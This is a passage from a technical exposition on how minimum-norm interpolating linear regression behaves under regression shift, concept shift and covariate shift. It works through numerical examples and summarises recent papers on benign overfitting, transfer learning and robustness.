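The relation is different if the extra features are random transforms of the same few inputs, because they can help the model approximate the true function better. For such models, with the sample size fixed and more features than observations, Wang and colleagues find that the excess risk falls linearly as the squared norm falls. Whether a solution with a smaller norm predicts better therefore depends on what the extra features contribute, which may be nothing. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that ridgeless stock-return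 forecasts from 12,000 random features move towards the historical average and do not beat it.

The identity also separates the effects of a regression shift. The prediction variance, β̂'Σ₀β̂, does not depend on the new coefficients β₀, so it stays the same. The covariance between predictions and outcomes, β̂'Σ₀β₀, can shrink to zero or turn negative. Predictions can therefore be as steady as before even when they are no longer correlated with the outcome.

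### Predictions as weighted sums of training outcomes

Putting β̂ = X'(XX')⁻¹y into the prediction gives a second way to read it:

x₀'β̂ = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where w = (XX')⁻¹Xx₀.

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Nagel (2025) points out in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the weights are the coefficients from a regression of the new feature vector, x₀, on the training feature vectors. They give the combination of training vectors closest to x₀, so a training vector that resembles x₀ tends to get more weight. The weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

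In the one-observation example, the weight is 1/5 for the new input (1, 0) and 2/5 for (0, 1), which gives the predictions 1 and 2. With n = 100 equal-variance features' worth of observations

 and normal inputs, a typical weight is about 1/3 in size if p = 110 and about 1/30 if p = 1,000. A new input in 1,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so the prediction draws very little on any training outcome. This is the low volatility of large models seen from the side of the data.

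Predictions far from the training data depend on the features. With raw linear features, the weights are proportional to x₀, so an input ten times as large gives a prediction ten times as large. For example, the minimum-norm solution (1, 2) predicts 1 at (1, 0) and 1,000 at (1000, 0). A small norm slows this growth but puts no limit on it. The prediction stays the same only when the input moves perpendicular to β̂, such as by a multiple of (−2, 1).

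Random Fourier features keep predictions within bounds. They start from a few original variables, collected in a vector u, and p/2 random vectors ω with independent standard normal entries. Each ω yields two features,

√(2/p) · sin(hω'u) and √(2/p) · cos(hω'u),

where h is a constant that the analyst chooses. Because sin² + cos² = 1, the squares of all p features add up to exactly 1 for every u. No prediction can then exceed ‖β̂‖ in size, however far the inputs shift.

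As p grows, the product of the feature vectors for two inputs u and v approaches the Gaussian kernel, exp(−h²‖u − v‖²/2), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls quickly towards zero with distance. Far from all the training inputs, the weight on every training outcome is close to zero, so the prediction is also close to zero, or to the intercept in a model that has one. With h = 2, the value Kelly and colleagues use, and a single training outcome of 5, the model predicts about 3.03 at a distance of 0.5 from the training input, 0.68 at a distance of 1 and 0.002 at a distance of 2. A prediction near zero far from the training inputs reflects only the lack of similar inputs, and the true expected outcome could be large.

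Gaussian-kernel predictions can still be volatile close to the training data, because ‖β̂‖ itself can be large. Suppose two training inputs lie 0.1 apart and have outcomes of 1 and −1, perhaps because of noise. To fit both, the model needs a coefficient vector of length 10. Half a unit from the inputs' midpoint, it then predicts about 6 on one side and −6 on the other. At a distance of 3 from the midpoint, the prediction is practically zero.

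The kernel result also holds only for features in the form given above. Kelly and colleagues divide each random feature by its standard deviation in the training window, so the feature vectors no longer have length 1. A feature that barely varied during training can take a very large value on a new input. Nagel has no exact formula for this case, but finds that a slightly adjusted kernel formula closely reproduces the stock-return forecasts, with a correlation of 0.93.

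## When the relationship between inputs and outcome changes

Under regression shift, the test outcomes follow new coefficients, β₀, but the minimum-norm solution is fitted only to training data that follow β. The effect on test error depends on how much of β the solution retains and on how β differs from β₀.

### The excess risk with equal variances

The solution is still β̂ = Pβ + X'(XX')⁻¹ε, where P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the n training directions. Subtracting β₀, and splitting it into Pβ₀ and (I − P)β₀, gives the coefficient error:

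β̂ − β₀ = P(β − β₀) − (I − P)β₀ + X'(XX')⁻¹ε.

The first two parts are perpendicular, and the noise has mean zero, so on average the three squared lengths simply add up. If all features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and c is above 1, P keeps a share 1/c of a vector's squared length on average. For large n and p, therefore,

excess risk ≈ σ²/(c − 1) + ‖β − β₀‖²/c + (1 − 1/c)‖β₀‖².

Coqueret and Laguerre obtain this limit by extending the 2019 result of Hastie and colleagues. For c below 1, P is the identity matrix, so the solution misses no component of the coefficients and the excess risk includes the full change in them. The excess risk is then σ²c/(1 − c) + ‖β − β₀‖².

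The first term is the absorbed noise, which the drift doesn't affect. The last is the missed signal, now measured on the new coefficients. The middle term is the error caused by the drift. It includes only a share 1/c of the drift, because the solution learned only that share of the old relationship. In all other directions the solution's coefficients are zero, so no outdated estimate there adds to the error.

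In the example with the single observation (1, 2), the excess risk rose from 5 to 25 when the true coefficients changed from (3, 1) to (−3, −1). The difference β − β₀ is (6, 2), and its part along (1, 2) is (2, 4), which contributes 20 of the 25. The part of the new coefficients perpendicular to (1, 2) is (−2, 1), which contributes the other 5.

### When the old fit still beats predicting zero

The zero predictor has an excess risk of ‖β₀‖². Multiplying out the squares in the risk formula makes the comparison easy:

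excess risk ≈ ‖β₀‖² + σ²/(c − 1) − (2⟨β, β₀⟩ − ‖β‖²)/c.

Here ⟨β, β₀⟩ is the inner product of the old and new coefficients, their alignment. For c above 1, the minimum-norm solution beats the zero predictor when

2⟨β, β₀⟩ − ‖β‖² > σ²c/(c − 1).

Call the left-hand side g. It equals ‖β₀‖² − ‖β − β₀‖², the new signal minus the size of the change. If nothing changes, g is ‖β‖². A regression shift therefore has the same effect on this comparison as a weaker signal, and the earlier results on double descent still apply with g/σ² as the signal-to-noise ratio. In particular, if g is no larger than σ², the solution is worse than predicting zero for every c above 1.

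Suppose β and β₀ both have length 1, and σ² = 0.25. The alignment is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the zero predictor has an excess risk of 1.

| c = p/n | Alignment 1 | Alignment 0.5 | Alignment 0 | Break-even alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 3.50 | 4.41 | none |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.64 |

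At c = 2, the solution stops being useful once the alignment falls below 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. This is a fairly modest change. The new coefficients still point in broadly the same direction as the old, and predictions still correlate positively with outcomes, but the predictions are too large for the weakened relationship.

As alignment falls from full to none, excess risk in this table rises by 2 units at c = 0.5, 1 at c = 2 and only 0.2 at c = 10, so the larger models are less sensitive to the change. But the model with c = 10 already predicted poorly, with an error of 0.93 before anything changed. Below an alignment of 0.5, the overparametrised model with c = 2 has a lower error than the smaller one with c = 0.5, but both are worse than predicting zero.

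### Features missing from the model

Real models rarely include every feature that matters. Coqueret and Laguerre let the outcome depend on further, unmeasured features, with coefficients θ in training and θ₀ in the test data. If all features are independent with variance 1, and c still counts only the measured ones, the excess risk for c above 1 becomes

(σ² + ‖θ‖²)/(c − 1) + ‖β − β₀‖²/c + (1 − 1/c)‖β₀‖² + ‖θ₀‖².

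As before, the omitted effects act as extra noise in training, here with variance ‖θ‖². In the test data they add ‖θ₀‖² to the error of any model without those features, including the zero predictor. The break-even condition therefore changes only in that σ² + ‖θ‖² replaces σ² on the right-hand side. With c = 2, σ² = 0.25 and ‖θ‖² = 0.25, the solution ties with the zero predictor if the measured coefficients have not changed, and any rotation makes it do worse than the zero predictor.

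The difference between θ and θ₀ does not appear in the formula, because the measured features carry no information about the omitted ones. If the measured and omitted features are correlated, a change in the omitted features can show up as drift in β, as in the example of West Virginia and Maryland.

### Unequal variances

With unequal variances, an overparametrised model can keep much more than 1/c of the old relationship, and so it can lose much more. Coqueret and Laguerre leave this case open, but a formula for it appears in work on knowledge distillation, a technique for training one model on the predictions of another. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, study a minimum-norm solution that learns from one set of coefficients and faces another in the test, which is exactly a regression shift. In terms of the hidden penalty μ and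 the kept fractions fᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + μ), their result reads

excess risk ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ(fᵢβᵢ − β₀ᵢ)² + (K/n)(σ² + Q),

where K is again the sum of the fᵢ² and Q is the excess risk that the same solution would have had without a change. The first sum compares what the solution kept of each old coefficient with the new one. The second term is the disturbance from noise and missed signal in the training data, which the change does not affect. The proof assumes normally distributed features, a ratio p/n within fixed limits and variances bounded away from zero.

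In the benign-overfitting example with 10 strong and 10,000 weak directions, the excess risk without a change is 0.035. If the strong coefficients rotate while keeping their length, the excess risk rises to 0.94 at an alignment of 0.5 and to 1.84 at an alignment of zero. With equal variances and the same n and p, it would stay within about 0.02 of 1 at both alignments.

Still, the benign model tolerates a larger rotation before it does worse than the zero predictor. Its break-even alignment is about 0.47, compared with 0.75 for equal variances and c = 2, because noise adds little to its error. Benign overfitting thus gives no more protection against regression shift than any accurate model of the old relationship would.

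### Changes that do little harm, or help

A change in the coefficients after training can lower the excess risk of an overparametrised model. With equal variances, the solution's average over training samples is β/c, so the excess risk is lowest when the new coefficients β₀ equal β/c and rises as they move away from it. At c = 2, if every coefficient halves after training, the model's excess risk falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The zero predictor's excess risk falls further, from 1 to 0.25, so the model goes from outperforming the zero predictor to having twice its excess risk.

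The reverse happens when the old effects grow stronger. If every coefficient becomes 1.5 times as large, the excess risk at c = 2 doubles to 1.50, because the model misses more of the signal. The zero predictor's excess risk rises more, to 2.25, so the model's advantage over it grows from 0.25 to 0.75. Coqueret and Laguerre show that the covariance between predictions and outcomes rises whenever the change β₀ − β has a positive inner product with β. Such a change therefore makes the predictions more useful but less accurate.

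Instead of keeping the training data fixed, as in these comparisons, Ildiz and colleagues fix the test coefficients at β₀ and look for the training coefficients that give the lowest error. If p is below n, or if all variances are equal, no training coefficients do better than β₀. In an overparametrised model with unequal variances, some training coefficients other than β₀ always do better. The best ones are larger than β₀ in directions where the kept fraction fᵢ exceeds K/n, and smaller in the others.

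In the benign example, the best strong coefficients in training are about 11% larger than in the test data. The solution keeps 90% of these inflated values, which puts it almost exactly at the test values, and the excess risk drops from 0.035 to 0.026. Shrinkage and drift happen to cancel here, and there is no reason to expect natural changes to follow this pattern. Ildiz and colleagues saw no such accidental gain when they trained an image classifier on the labels of three smaller networks. It beat those networks but did worse than a classifier trained on the true labels.

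### When more training data make predictions worse

More data from the old relationship lets a model learn it more precisely, which makes the model's predictions worse if the new relationship is different enough. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) work out how different it must be.

To keep the error peak at p = n out of the comparison, they give ridge regression the penalty that is best for unchanged data, λ = cσ²/‖β‖² with equal variances. (The best penalty for changed data is generally a different one.) At this penalty, their formula for the excess risk simplifies to

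excess risk ≈ ‖β₀‖² − ηg,

where g is 2⟨β, β₀⟩ − ‖β‖² as before, and η is the share of β that the average solution keeps. This share rises steadily from 0 without data to 1 with unlimited data. More data therefore help if g is positive and hurt if it is negative. In terms of the angle between β and β₀ and the ratio of their lengths, data help when

(‖β₀‖/‖β‖) · cos(angle) > 1/2.

The noise variance affects how fast the error moves but does not affect its direction. For unit-length coefficients and σ² = 0.25, the excess risk is as follows:

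| Alignment | No data | c = 2 | c = 0.5 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 2 |

Without data, ridge regression predicts zero, so in the lower two rows the analyst would have done best with no data. The same threshold applies to several kinds of change. If all effects shrink by a common factor, more data hurt once less than half of each effect remains. If the coefficients rotate without changing length, more data hurt once the rotation exceeds 60 degrees. If some features keep their effects and the others lose theirs entirely, more data help only if the surviving features carried more than half of the signal.

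When features have unequal variances, the error can both rise and fall as the sample grows. Nguyen and colleagues examine a case where half the features have ten times the variance of the other half, and the signal is split equally between the two groups. A model needs fewer data to learn the effects of high-variance features. If only those effects change, the error first rises as the model learns the outdated effects, then falls as it learns the ones that still hold. If only the effects of the low-variance features change, the error falls at first, then rises once the sample is large enough. In this second case, an analyst who tested only small samples would see the error falling and could wrongly conclude that a larger sample was safe.

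Nguyen and colleagues also tested the theory on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained a small one to read a list of input-outcome pairs and then predict the outcome for a new input, using about a million linear relationships with 32 features each. In the test, the listed pairs followed one set of coefficients and the final outcome followed another. The transformer's errors agreed closely with the ridge formula, and when the coefficients changed strongly, longer lists made the predictions worse. Agreement was poorer when a transformer trained on features with equal variances was tested on features with unequal variances. Its error then peaked more sharply than the theory for ordinary ridge regression predicts.

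In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used logistic regression to classify images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They broke the images into uncorrelated components and shuffled the low-variance ones across test images, so that these components no longer helped predict the label. When few components remained intact, models trained on 60,000 images did worse than models trained on 10,000. This supports the idea that more training data can hurt in classification too, although the change is artificial and the result only qualitative. They note that their theory covers a single abrupt change, and gradual drift remains open.

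### Adding new data to old

Often some observations of the new relationship are available by the time anyone notices the change. The obvious step is to add them to the old data and fit everything together. Song, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, analyse the minimum-norm solution for n₁ old and n₂ new observations, with n = n₁ + n₂ still below p. For equal variances, its excess risk on new data is approximately

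σ²n/(p − n) + (1 − n/p)‖β₀‖² + [n₁(p − n₁)/(p(p − n))]‖β − β₀‖².

When n₂ = 0, the factor in square brackets is n/p = 1/c and the formula reduces to the one for old data alone. Adding new observations makes that factor larger. The old outcomes follow β and the new ones follow β₀, and an interpolating solution must fit both sets exactly. The difference between β and β₀ acts like extra noise in the old outcomes.

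Suppose p = 600, with 300 old observations, 100 new ones, unit-length coefficients and σ² = 0.1. At an alignment of 0.5, the old data alone give an excess risk of 1.10 and the new data alone give 0.85. Pooling them gives 1.28, worse than either alone. Pooling beats using the new data alone only if the alignment is above about 0.79. If σ² were above 0.28, pooling would hurt even if the coefficients had not changed, because the larger sample is closer to the interpolation threshold.

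Giving the new observations more weight makes no difference to an interpolating model, because it fits every outcome exactly and leaves no errors to weigh against each other. Song and colleagues offer a way to estimate the noise and the size of the change from the two samples when variances are equal, so that an analyst can decide whether to pool. They caution that when the signal is very weak, the zero predictor can beat both the pooled and the new-only fit.

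### Training on classes, predicting amounts

The relationship can also change because the training outcomes are a cruder measure of the quantity of interest. For example, a bank may know only whether it made a profit or a loss on each past customer, but want to predict the amount. *Task Shift* (LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar, 2025) studies this situation for the minimum-norm solution. The training outcome is the sign of x'β, +1 or −1, and the test outcome is x'β itself, without noise.

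For normally distributed inputs, this is close to a regression shift in which only the length of the coefficients changes. Let S be the standard deviation of the true outcome x'β. The best linear approximation to its sign is x'β multiplied by √(2/π)/S, or about 0.80/S. The labels preserve the direction of β but lose its scale, since a customer who loses one dollar gets the same label as one who loses a million.

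LaBonte and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution inherits this factor. They assume that p is far larger than n, that relatively few features matter, and that the feature variances allow the solution to average out errors in the labels. In the limit, the solution multiplies each true coefficient by

(0.80/S) · b/(1 + b),

where b measures how strongly the feature stands out from the many weak directions. The second fraction is the familiar shrinkage from the hidden penalty and approaches 1 for strong features. The excess risk then goes to zero only if S happens to be 0.80, so that S² = 2/π.

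The errors can be large away from that value. If S is 1, predictions are 20% too small and the excess risk is 4% of the outcome variance. If S is 10, the solution captures 8% of each coefficient and the excess risk is 85% of the variance. If S is 0.1, predictions are eight times too large and the excess risk is about 49 times that of predicting zero. Changing the units from dollars to thousands of dollars is enough to move between such cases, so the size of the predictions is meaningless until someone calibrates it.

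The repair needs little new data, however. If S is known and the relevant features are all strong, rescaling their coefficients is enough. If S is unknown, LaBonte and colleagues use the label-trained solution only to identify the relevant features. If there are t of them, they select the t features with the largest coefficients in absolute value, then fit ordinary least squares on those features to a small number m of new observations with real-valued outcomes. The error is then of order tσ²/m, where σ² is the noise variance in the new observations. Without noise, t observations are enough to recover β exactly.

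In their simulations with two relevant features, this procedure worked even for feature variances at which the minimum-norm solution fails when trained on the real-valued outcomes. It depends on the features being uncorrelated and on only a few being relevant, so it does not suit signals in which many features each have a small effect. For such signals, LaBonte and colleagues find, under the simplifying assumption that all true outcomes have the same magnitude, that feature variances that make the error from using labels vanish also make the solution miss a share of the signal that does not vanish.

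## When the inputs change

Covariate shift (β₀ = β, but Σ₀ differs from Σ) can harm an interpolating model in ways that tests on data like the training data would not reveal. When overfitting is benign, nearly all the fitted noise is in the coefficients on directions in which the training inputs vary little. If new inputs vary strongly in those directions, they amplify the noise's effect on the predictions.

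### The general risk formula

In 2024 Patil and colleagues, in their work on out-of-distribution prediction, derived a formula for the error of ridge regression under any mixture of covariate shift and regression shift. It covers λ = 0. Let fᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + μ) again be the fraction of the coefficient that the solution keeps in direction i, and let m = μ(Σ + μI)⁻¹β be what it misses, with components (1 − fᵢ)βᵢ. The expected squared error on new data is then approximately the sum of five terms:

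- absorbed noise, σ²ṽ
- missed signal, m'Σ₀m + ṽ · m'Σm
- an interaction between missed signal and regression shift, 2m'Σ₀(β₀ − β)
- the regression shift itself, (β₀ − β)'Σ₀(β₀ − β)
- the variance of the test noise, which excess risk leaves out.

The number ṽ measures how strongly the test inputs pick up noise from the fitted coefficients. Let s₀ᵢ be the variance of the test inputs along direction i of the training data. Then

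ṽ = [Σᵢ fᵢ²s₀ᵢ/sᵢ]/(n − K),

where K is the sum of the fᵢ², as before. Each term of this sum, multiplied by σ², is a product of two quantities. One is σ²fᵢ²/(sᵢ(n − K)), the variance that training noise gives to the fitted coefficient in direction i. The other is s₀ᵢ, which determines how much that coefficient matters on new inputs. The training data fix the first quantity, and the test data fix the second.

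The error from the missed signal has two parts because this signal adds error directly, weighted by the test variances, and also acts as extra training noise, which enters the predictions through ṽ.

If Σ₀ = Σ, the formula reduces to the one for regression shift in the previous section. Under pure covariate shift, the third and fourth terms are zero. The proof assumes that n and p grow at a fixed ratio and that the variances stay within fixed limits, but it allows any test covariance and does not require a linear relationship. If the true relationship is curved, β and β₀ are its best linear approximations on the old and new inputs. A change in the inputs alone can make these differ, producing a regression shift in the linear model.

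### A hundredfold rise in the weak directions

Take n = 100 observations, 5 strong directions with variance 1 that carry all the signal, and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.001. This is the earlier benign example with half as many strong directions. At λ = 0, the equation for μ is

100 = 5/(1 + μ) + 10,000 × 0.001/(0.001 + μ),

which gives μ ≈ 0.104. The solution keeps 91% of each strong coefficient and just under 1% of each weak one, and K is about 5.02.

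Noise adds about 9.64σ² to the squared length of the coefficient vector, 9.60σ² of it in the weak directions. Each weak coefficient has only a ninth of the noise variance of a strong one, but there are 2,000 times as many weak coefficients. On data like the training data, the weak directions add 9.60σ² × 0.001, or 0.0096σ², to the excess risk and the strong ones add 0.043σ², so the noise term totals 0.053σ².

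If the test variance in the weak directions rises a hundredfold, to 0.1, while everything else stays the same, the weak directions contribute 0.96σ² and the noise term becomes 1.003σ². The weak directions still vary much less than the strong ones, and the outcome depends on the strong ones exactly as before.

With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the excess risk rises about twelvefold, from 0.023 to 0.27. The model is still useful, because the zero predictor has an excess risk of 1 both before and after the change. The model does worse than the zero predictor once the weak variances have grown about 400-fold. If they grow a thousandfold, so that the test inputs vary equally in all directions, the model's excess risk is about 2.5.

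An equally large change in the strong directions does less damage relative to the signal. If their test variance rises to 100, the model's excess risk rises to 2.0, while the zero predictor's rises to 100. The model's error stays at about 2% of the signal variance.

The minimum-norm solution would miss almost all of any signal in the weak directions, and the resulting error would grow with s₀ᵢ, as the error from absorbed noise does. But the zero predictor misses the same signal, so this hardly changes the comparison between the two. Absorbed noise does affect the comparison, because it adds an error that the zero predictor does not have.

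### Beneficial and malignant shifts

Mallinar and colleagues bound the same quantities for finite samples. Their upper and lower bounds on the noise term agree up to constant factors, if the weak directions are numerous enough for benign overfitting and the training and test inputs share the same principal directions. With k strong directions, both are proportional to

σ² · [(1/n) Σᵢ₍ᵢ≤ₖ₎ s₀ᵢ/sᵢ + n Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ s₀ᵢsᵢ/(Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ sᵢ)²].

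This expression follows from σ²ṽ by approximating fᵢ as 1 in strong directions and as sᵢ/μ in weak ones, where μ is roughly the total weak variance divided by n.

If every strong variance changes by a factor A and every weak one by a factor B, the expression simplifies to σ²(A · k/n + B · n/Rₖ), where Rₖ is the effective number of weak directions. In the example this is σ²(0.05A + 0.01B), which gives 0.06σ² without a change (A = B = 1) and 1.05σ² after the hundredfold rise (A = 1, B = 100). Both are close to the values from the exact formula.

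Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if it lowers the excess risk and malignant if it raises it. They classify shifts by the noise term, which dominated the excess risk in their benign examples. A shift is beneficial if neither factor is above 1 and at least one is below it, and malignant if neither is below 1 and at least one is above it. When one factor is above 1 and the other is below it, the result depends on the degree of overparametrisation. With relatively few weak directions (a large n/Rₖ), the change in the weak variances determines the result. With very many, their contribution is negligible, and the result depends on the change in the strong variances.

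Suppose the strong test variances double and the weak ones fall to a tenth. If the model has 1,000 weak directions, each with a training variance of 0.01, the noise term falls from 0.153σ² to 0.107σ². With 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, it rises from 0.053σ² to 0.087σ². The total test variance falls from 15 to 11 in both cases, so the total alone doesn't show whether a shift will help.

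The labels "beneficial" and "malignant" describe the error itself, regardless of the size of the signal. In the second case, with σ² = 0.25, the excess risk rises from 0.023 to 0.040, but the signal variance doubles. The model's error is a slightly smaller share of the signal than before, so an analyst who cares about the share of variance explained would not call this shift malignant.

Mallinar and colleagues also conclude that overparametrisation makes the solution more robust, because the noise term stays small under a larger factor B when Rₖ is larger. This is true for proportional changes. If the 10,000 weak directions were 100,000 with variance 0.0001 each, a hundredfold rise in their variance would add only about 0.1σ² to the test error. But if the test variance rises to a fixed level, such as 0.1 in every weak direction, splitting the same total training variance among more directions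 does not help. Noise still contributes about 9.6σ² to the squared length of the weak coefficients, so a test variance of 0.1 produces an error of about 0.96σ², however many directions there are.

### Experiments with images and neural networks

To test the classification on real inputs, Mallinar and colleagues fitted the minimum-norm solution to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with its ten classes merged into two. They then tested it on corrupted copies of the test photographs. The solution was more accurate on blurred photographs than on the originals. Blurring removes fine detail, which reduces the variance in weak directions. Pixel noise increases that variance, and it made the solution less accurate.

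They also combined the two corruptions, which lowered the variance in the strong directions and raised it in the weak ones. The combined change helped in the severely overparametrised setting and hurt in the mildly overparametrised one, as the theory predicts. This agreement is encouraging because the tests violate two of the theory's assumptions, that the original and corrupted images share principal directions and that a linear model generated the labels. But Mallinar and colleagues chose blur and noise because their variances matched the patterns of interest, so the result gives little indication of how often natural shifts follow such patterns.

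Their experiments with neural networks separate the number of parameters from the dimension of the input, which are the same in a linear model. They trained three-layer networks almost to interpolation on simulated data. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were observations, beneficial and malignant shifts had the predicted effects at every network width. When the inputs had fewer dimensions than there were observations, both kinds of shift raised the error, although the "beneficial" one raised it less. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed the second pattern. Having many more parameters than observations therefore wasn't enough to make a network behave like the minimum-norm linear solution under covariate shift.

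### When benign overfitting survives

Real test inputs rarely share the principal directions of the training inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that they do and allows any test covariance. It starts from the known bounds for unchanged data and gives the factors by which a shift can multiply them.

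For the noise term, the strong part is multiplied by the average ratio of test to training variance across the strong directions. The weak part is multiplied by

(Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ sᵢs₀ᵢ)/(Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹥ₖ₎ sᵢ²),

a weighted average of the same ratio across the weak directions. For the missed signal, the factor is the largest variance ratio in the strong directions plus (n/rₖ) times the ratio of the largest weak test variance to the largest weak training variance. Here rₖ measures how many weak directions there effectively are, as in the earlier conditions for benign overfitting.

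In the hundredfold example, the missed-signal factor rises from 1.01 to 2, and the exact formula gives a similar proportional increase, from 0.0093 to 0.018. The added error comes mainly from the weak part of the noise term, which is multiplied by 100.

If all these factors stay below some constant as n grows, the excess risk falls at the same rate as without a shift. Tang and colleagues find that the weak test variance can be spread across the weak directions in any way, provided its total is limited. Only the training data need many weak directions of similar variance. In the example, concentrating the total weak test variance of 10 in a single direction leaves the average noise term unchanged, because every weak coefficient contains the same amount of noise on average.

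Their simulations confirm the rate. The simulations used 10 strong directions, n² weak ones with variance n^(−1.5), and random test covariances that multiplied either the strong or the weak part of the bound by 5, 25 or 100. Larger shifts gave larger errors at every sample size, but the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution always fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Benign overfitting can therefore persist under a shift that greatly increases the error at a given sample size. An analyst with only one dataset may care more about that increase than about the rate.

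The effect also depends on whether the training inputs change too. In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) study which changes of covariance preserve benign overfitting when the training and test inputs change together. They prove that changing k directions, by any amount, alters K/n by at most 3k/n. In the example, if one weak direction were given a variance of 1,000 in both datasets, K/n would rise from 0.05 to at most 0.08, because the model would learn that direction from the training data. If only the test inputs had this variance, that direction would add 0.96σ² to the noise term, as much as the hundredfold rise in the variance of all 10,000 weak directions.

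When the training inputs instead vary more than the test inputs, the noise term shrinks. If every training variance is four times the corresponding test variance, the kept fractions fᵢ and the missed signal are the same as without a shift, but the noise term is a quarter as large. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) calls such a uniform increase in the variances of the source data a "free-lunch" covariate shift, and uses its effect when transferring information from one dataset to another.

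Training data can also come from several sources whose inputs differ. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) compares one fit to all the data with an average of separate fits, when the sources have different input means but the same coefficients. Pooling generally does better for ridgeless fits, except when the pooled sample is at the interpolation threshold and the separate samples are well above it. So differences in the inputs alone are a much weaker reason to keep datasets apart than differences in the coefficients.

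### Ridge regression and principal component regression

A ridge penalty gives only limited help if the test inputs vary strongly in the weak directions. Tang and colleagues prove this with an example in which the training inputs have variance 1 in k strong directions, which carry all the signal. The training inputs have variance of order 1/√n in about √n weak directions and zero variance in the rest, while the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The excess risk of ridge regression is then at least a constant times 1/√n, whatever the penalty.

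A rough calculation explains the rate. Suppose there are exactly √n weak directions with variance 1/√n each. Without a penalty, noise gives each weak coefficient a variance of σ²/(n/√n) = σ²/√n. Together, these coefficients add about σ² to the excess risk, however large n becomes. A penalty λ well above 1/√n reduces this to about σ²/(nλ²), but it also shrinks the strong coefficients, which adds about λ²‖β‖². As λ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ² = σ/(‖β‖√n), where it is 2σ‖β‖/√n.

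Principal component regression avoids this conflict by using only the strong directions. In the version that Tang and colleagues analyse, the analyst splits the sample in half, uses the first half to estimate the k directions in which the inputs vary most, and uses the second half to fit ordinary least squares to the inputs' components along those directions. All other directions get a coefficient of zero, so noise cannot affect their coefficients. The excess risk is the usual least-squares noise for k features, which is of order 1/n, plus an error from estimating the directions, which in this example is also of order 1/n.

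For n = 10,000, ten strong directions, σ² = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the excess risk of ridge regression with the best penalty is about 0.005, while that of least squares on the true strong directions would be about 0.0001. In simulations with the same kind of data, Tang and colleagues found that the error of the best ridge fit fell as n^(−0.48) and that of principal component regression as n^(−0.99), close to the predicted exponents of −0.5 and −1.

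Unlike benign overfitting, principal component regression does not need many weak directions, but it does need a clear gap between strong and weak variances, a good choice of k, and a signal that lies almost entirely in the strong directions. The last condition is the hardest to check, because data that vary little in the weak directions contain little information about the coefficients there. If those directions affect the response, both methods will miss most of that effect.

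Partial least squares looks for combinations of features that covary with the outcome, so it selects directions by their relation to the outcome as well as by their variance. *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) gives more weight to training observations that resemble the test inputs. In simulations with a nonlinear outcome, the weighted version predicted better on average than the unweighted one at every level of shift. As with pooled data, such weights would not change an interpolating fit.

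### When the average input moves

Test inputs can also have a different mean from training inputs. The formula covers this case because Σ₀ contains average products of features, and a change in the mean adds to them. The damage depends on the direction of that change.

In the two-group example, the weak part of a training input has an average squared length of 10. Shifting the mean of the test inputs by that length raises the noise term by about 0.01σ² if the shift is in a random weak direction, and by about 96σ² if it is in exactly the direction of the noise in the weak coefficients. The second shift is very unlikely by chance, since it depends on the noise in one particular training sample, but an adversary who knew the fitted coefficients could choose it.

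*On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) studies ridgeless random-feature models under conditions that make overfitting benign. It finds that more features can lower the error under natural shifts, although earlier work had shown that they make a model more vulnerable to adversarial changes. The difference between natural shifts and adversarial changes helps explain these seemingly conflicting results.

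*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a minimum-norm classifier that interpolates noisy labels can acquire large coefficients on irrelevant features. These coefficients can lead to many errors when the mean of the irrelevant features moves against them, as the paper assumes. The paper also simulates a different linear classifier, with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients, on data with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones. With noisy labels, larger training samples made this classifier more accurate on data like the training data but less accurate on shifted data.

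Sanyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 400 neural networks trained on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label. Among networks that had fitted noisy labels exactly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. Without label noise, or when training stopped before the networks fitted the noise, the two accuracies rose together. Accuracy on familiar data can therefore be a misleading guide to robustness if a model has interpolated noise and the irrelevant features can shift.

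### Why larger models can be more robust

In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (2021), Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington proved results that seem to contradict the failure described above. They study random-feature regression, which turns d inputs into p features by applying random weights and a nonlinear function, then fits a linear model to those features. The outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. In the theory, n, d and p grow at fixed ratios.

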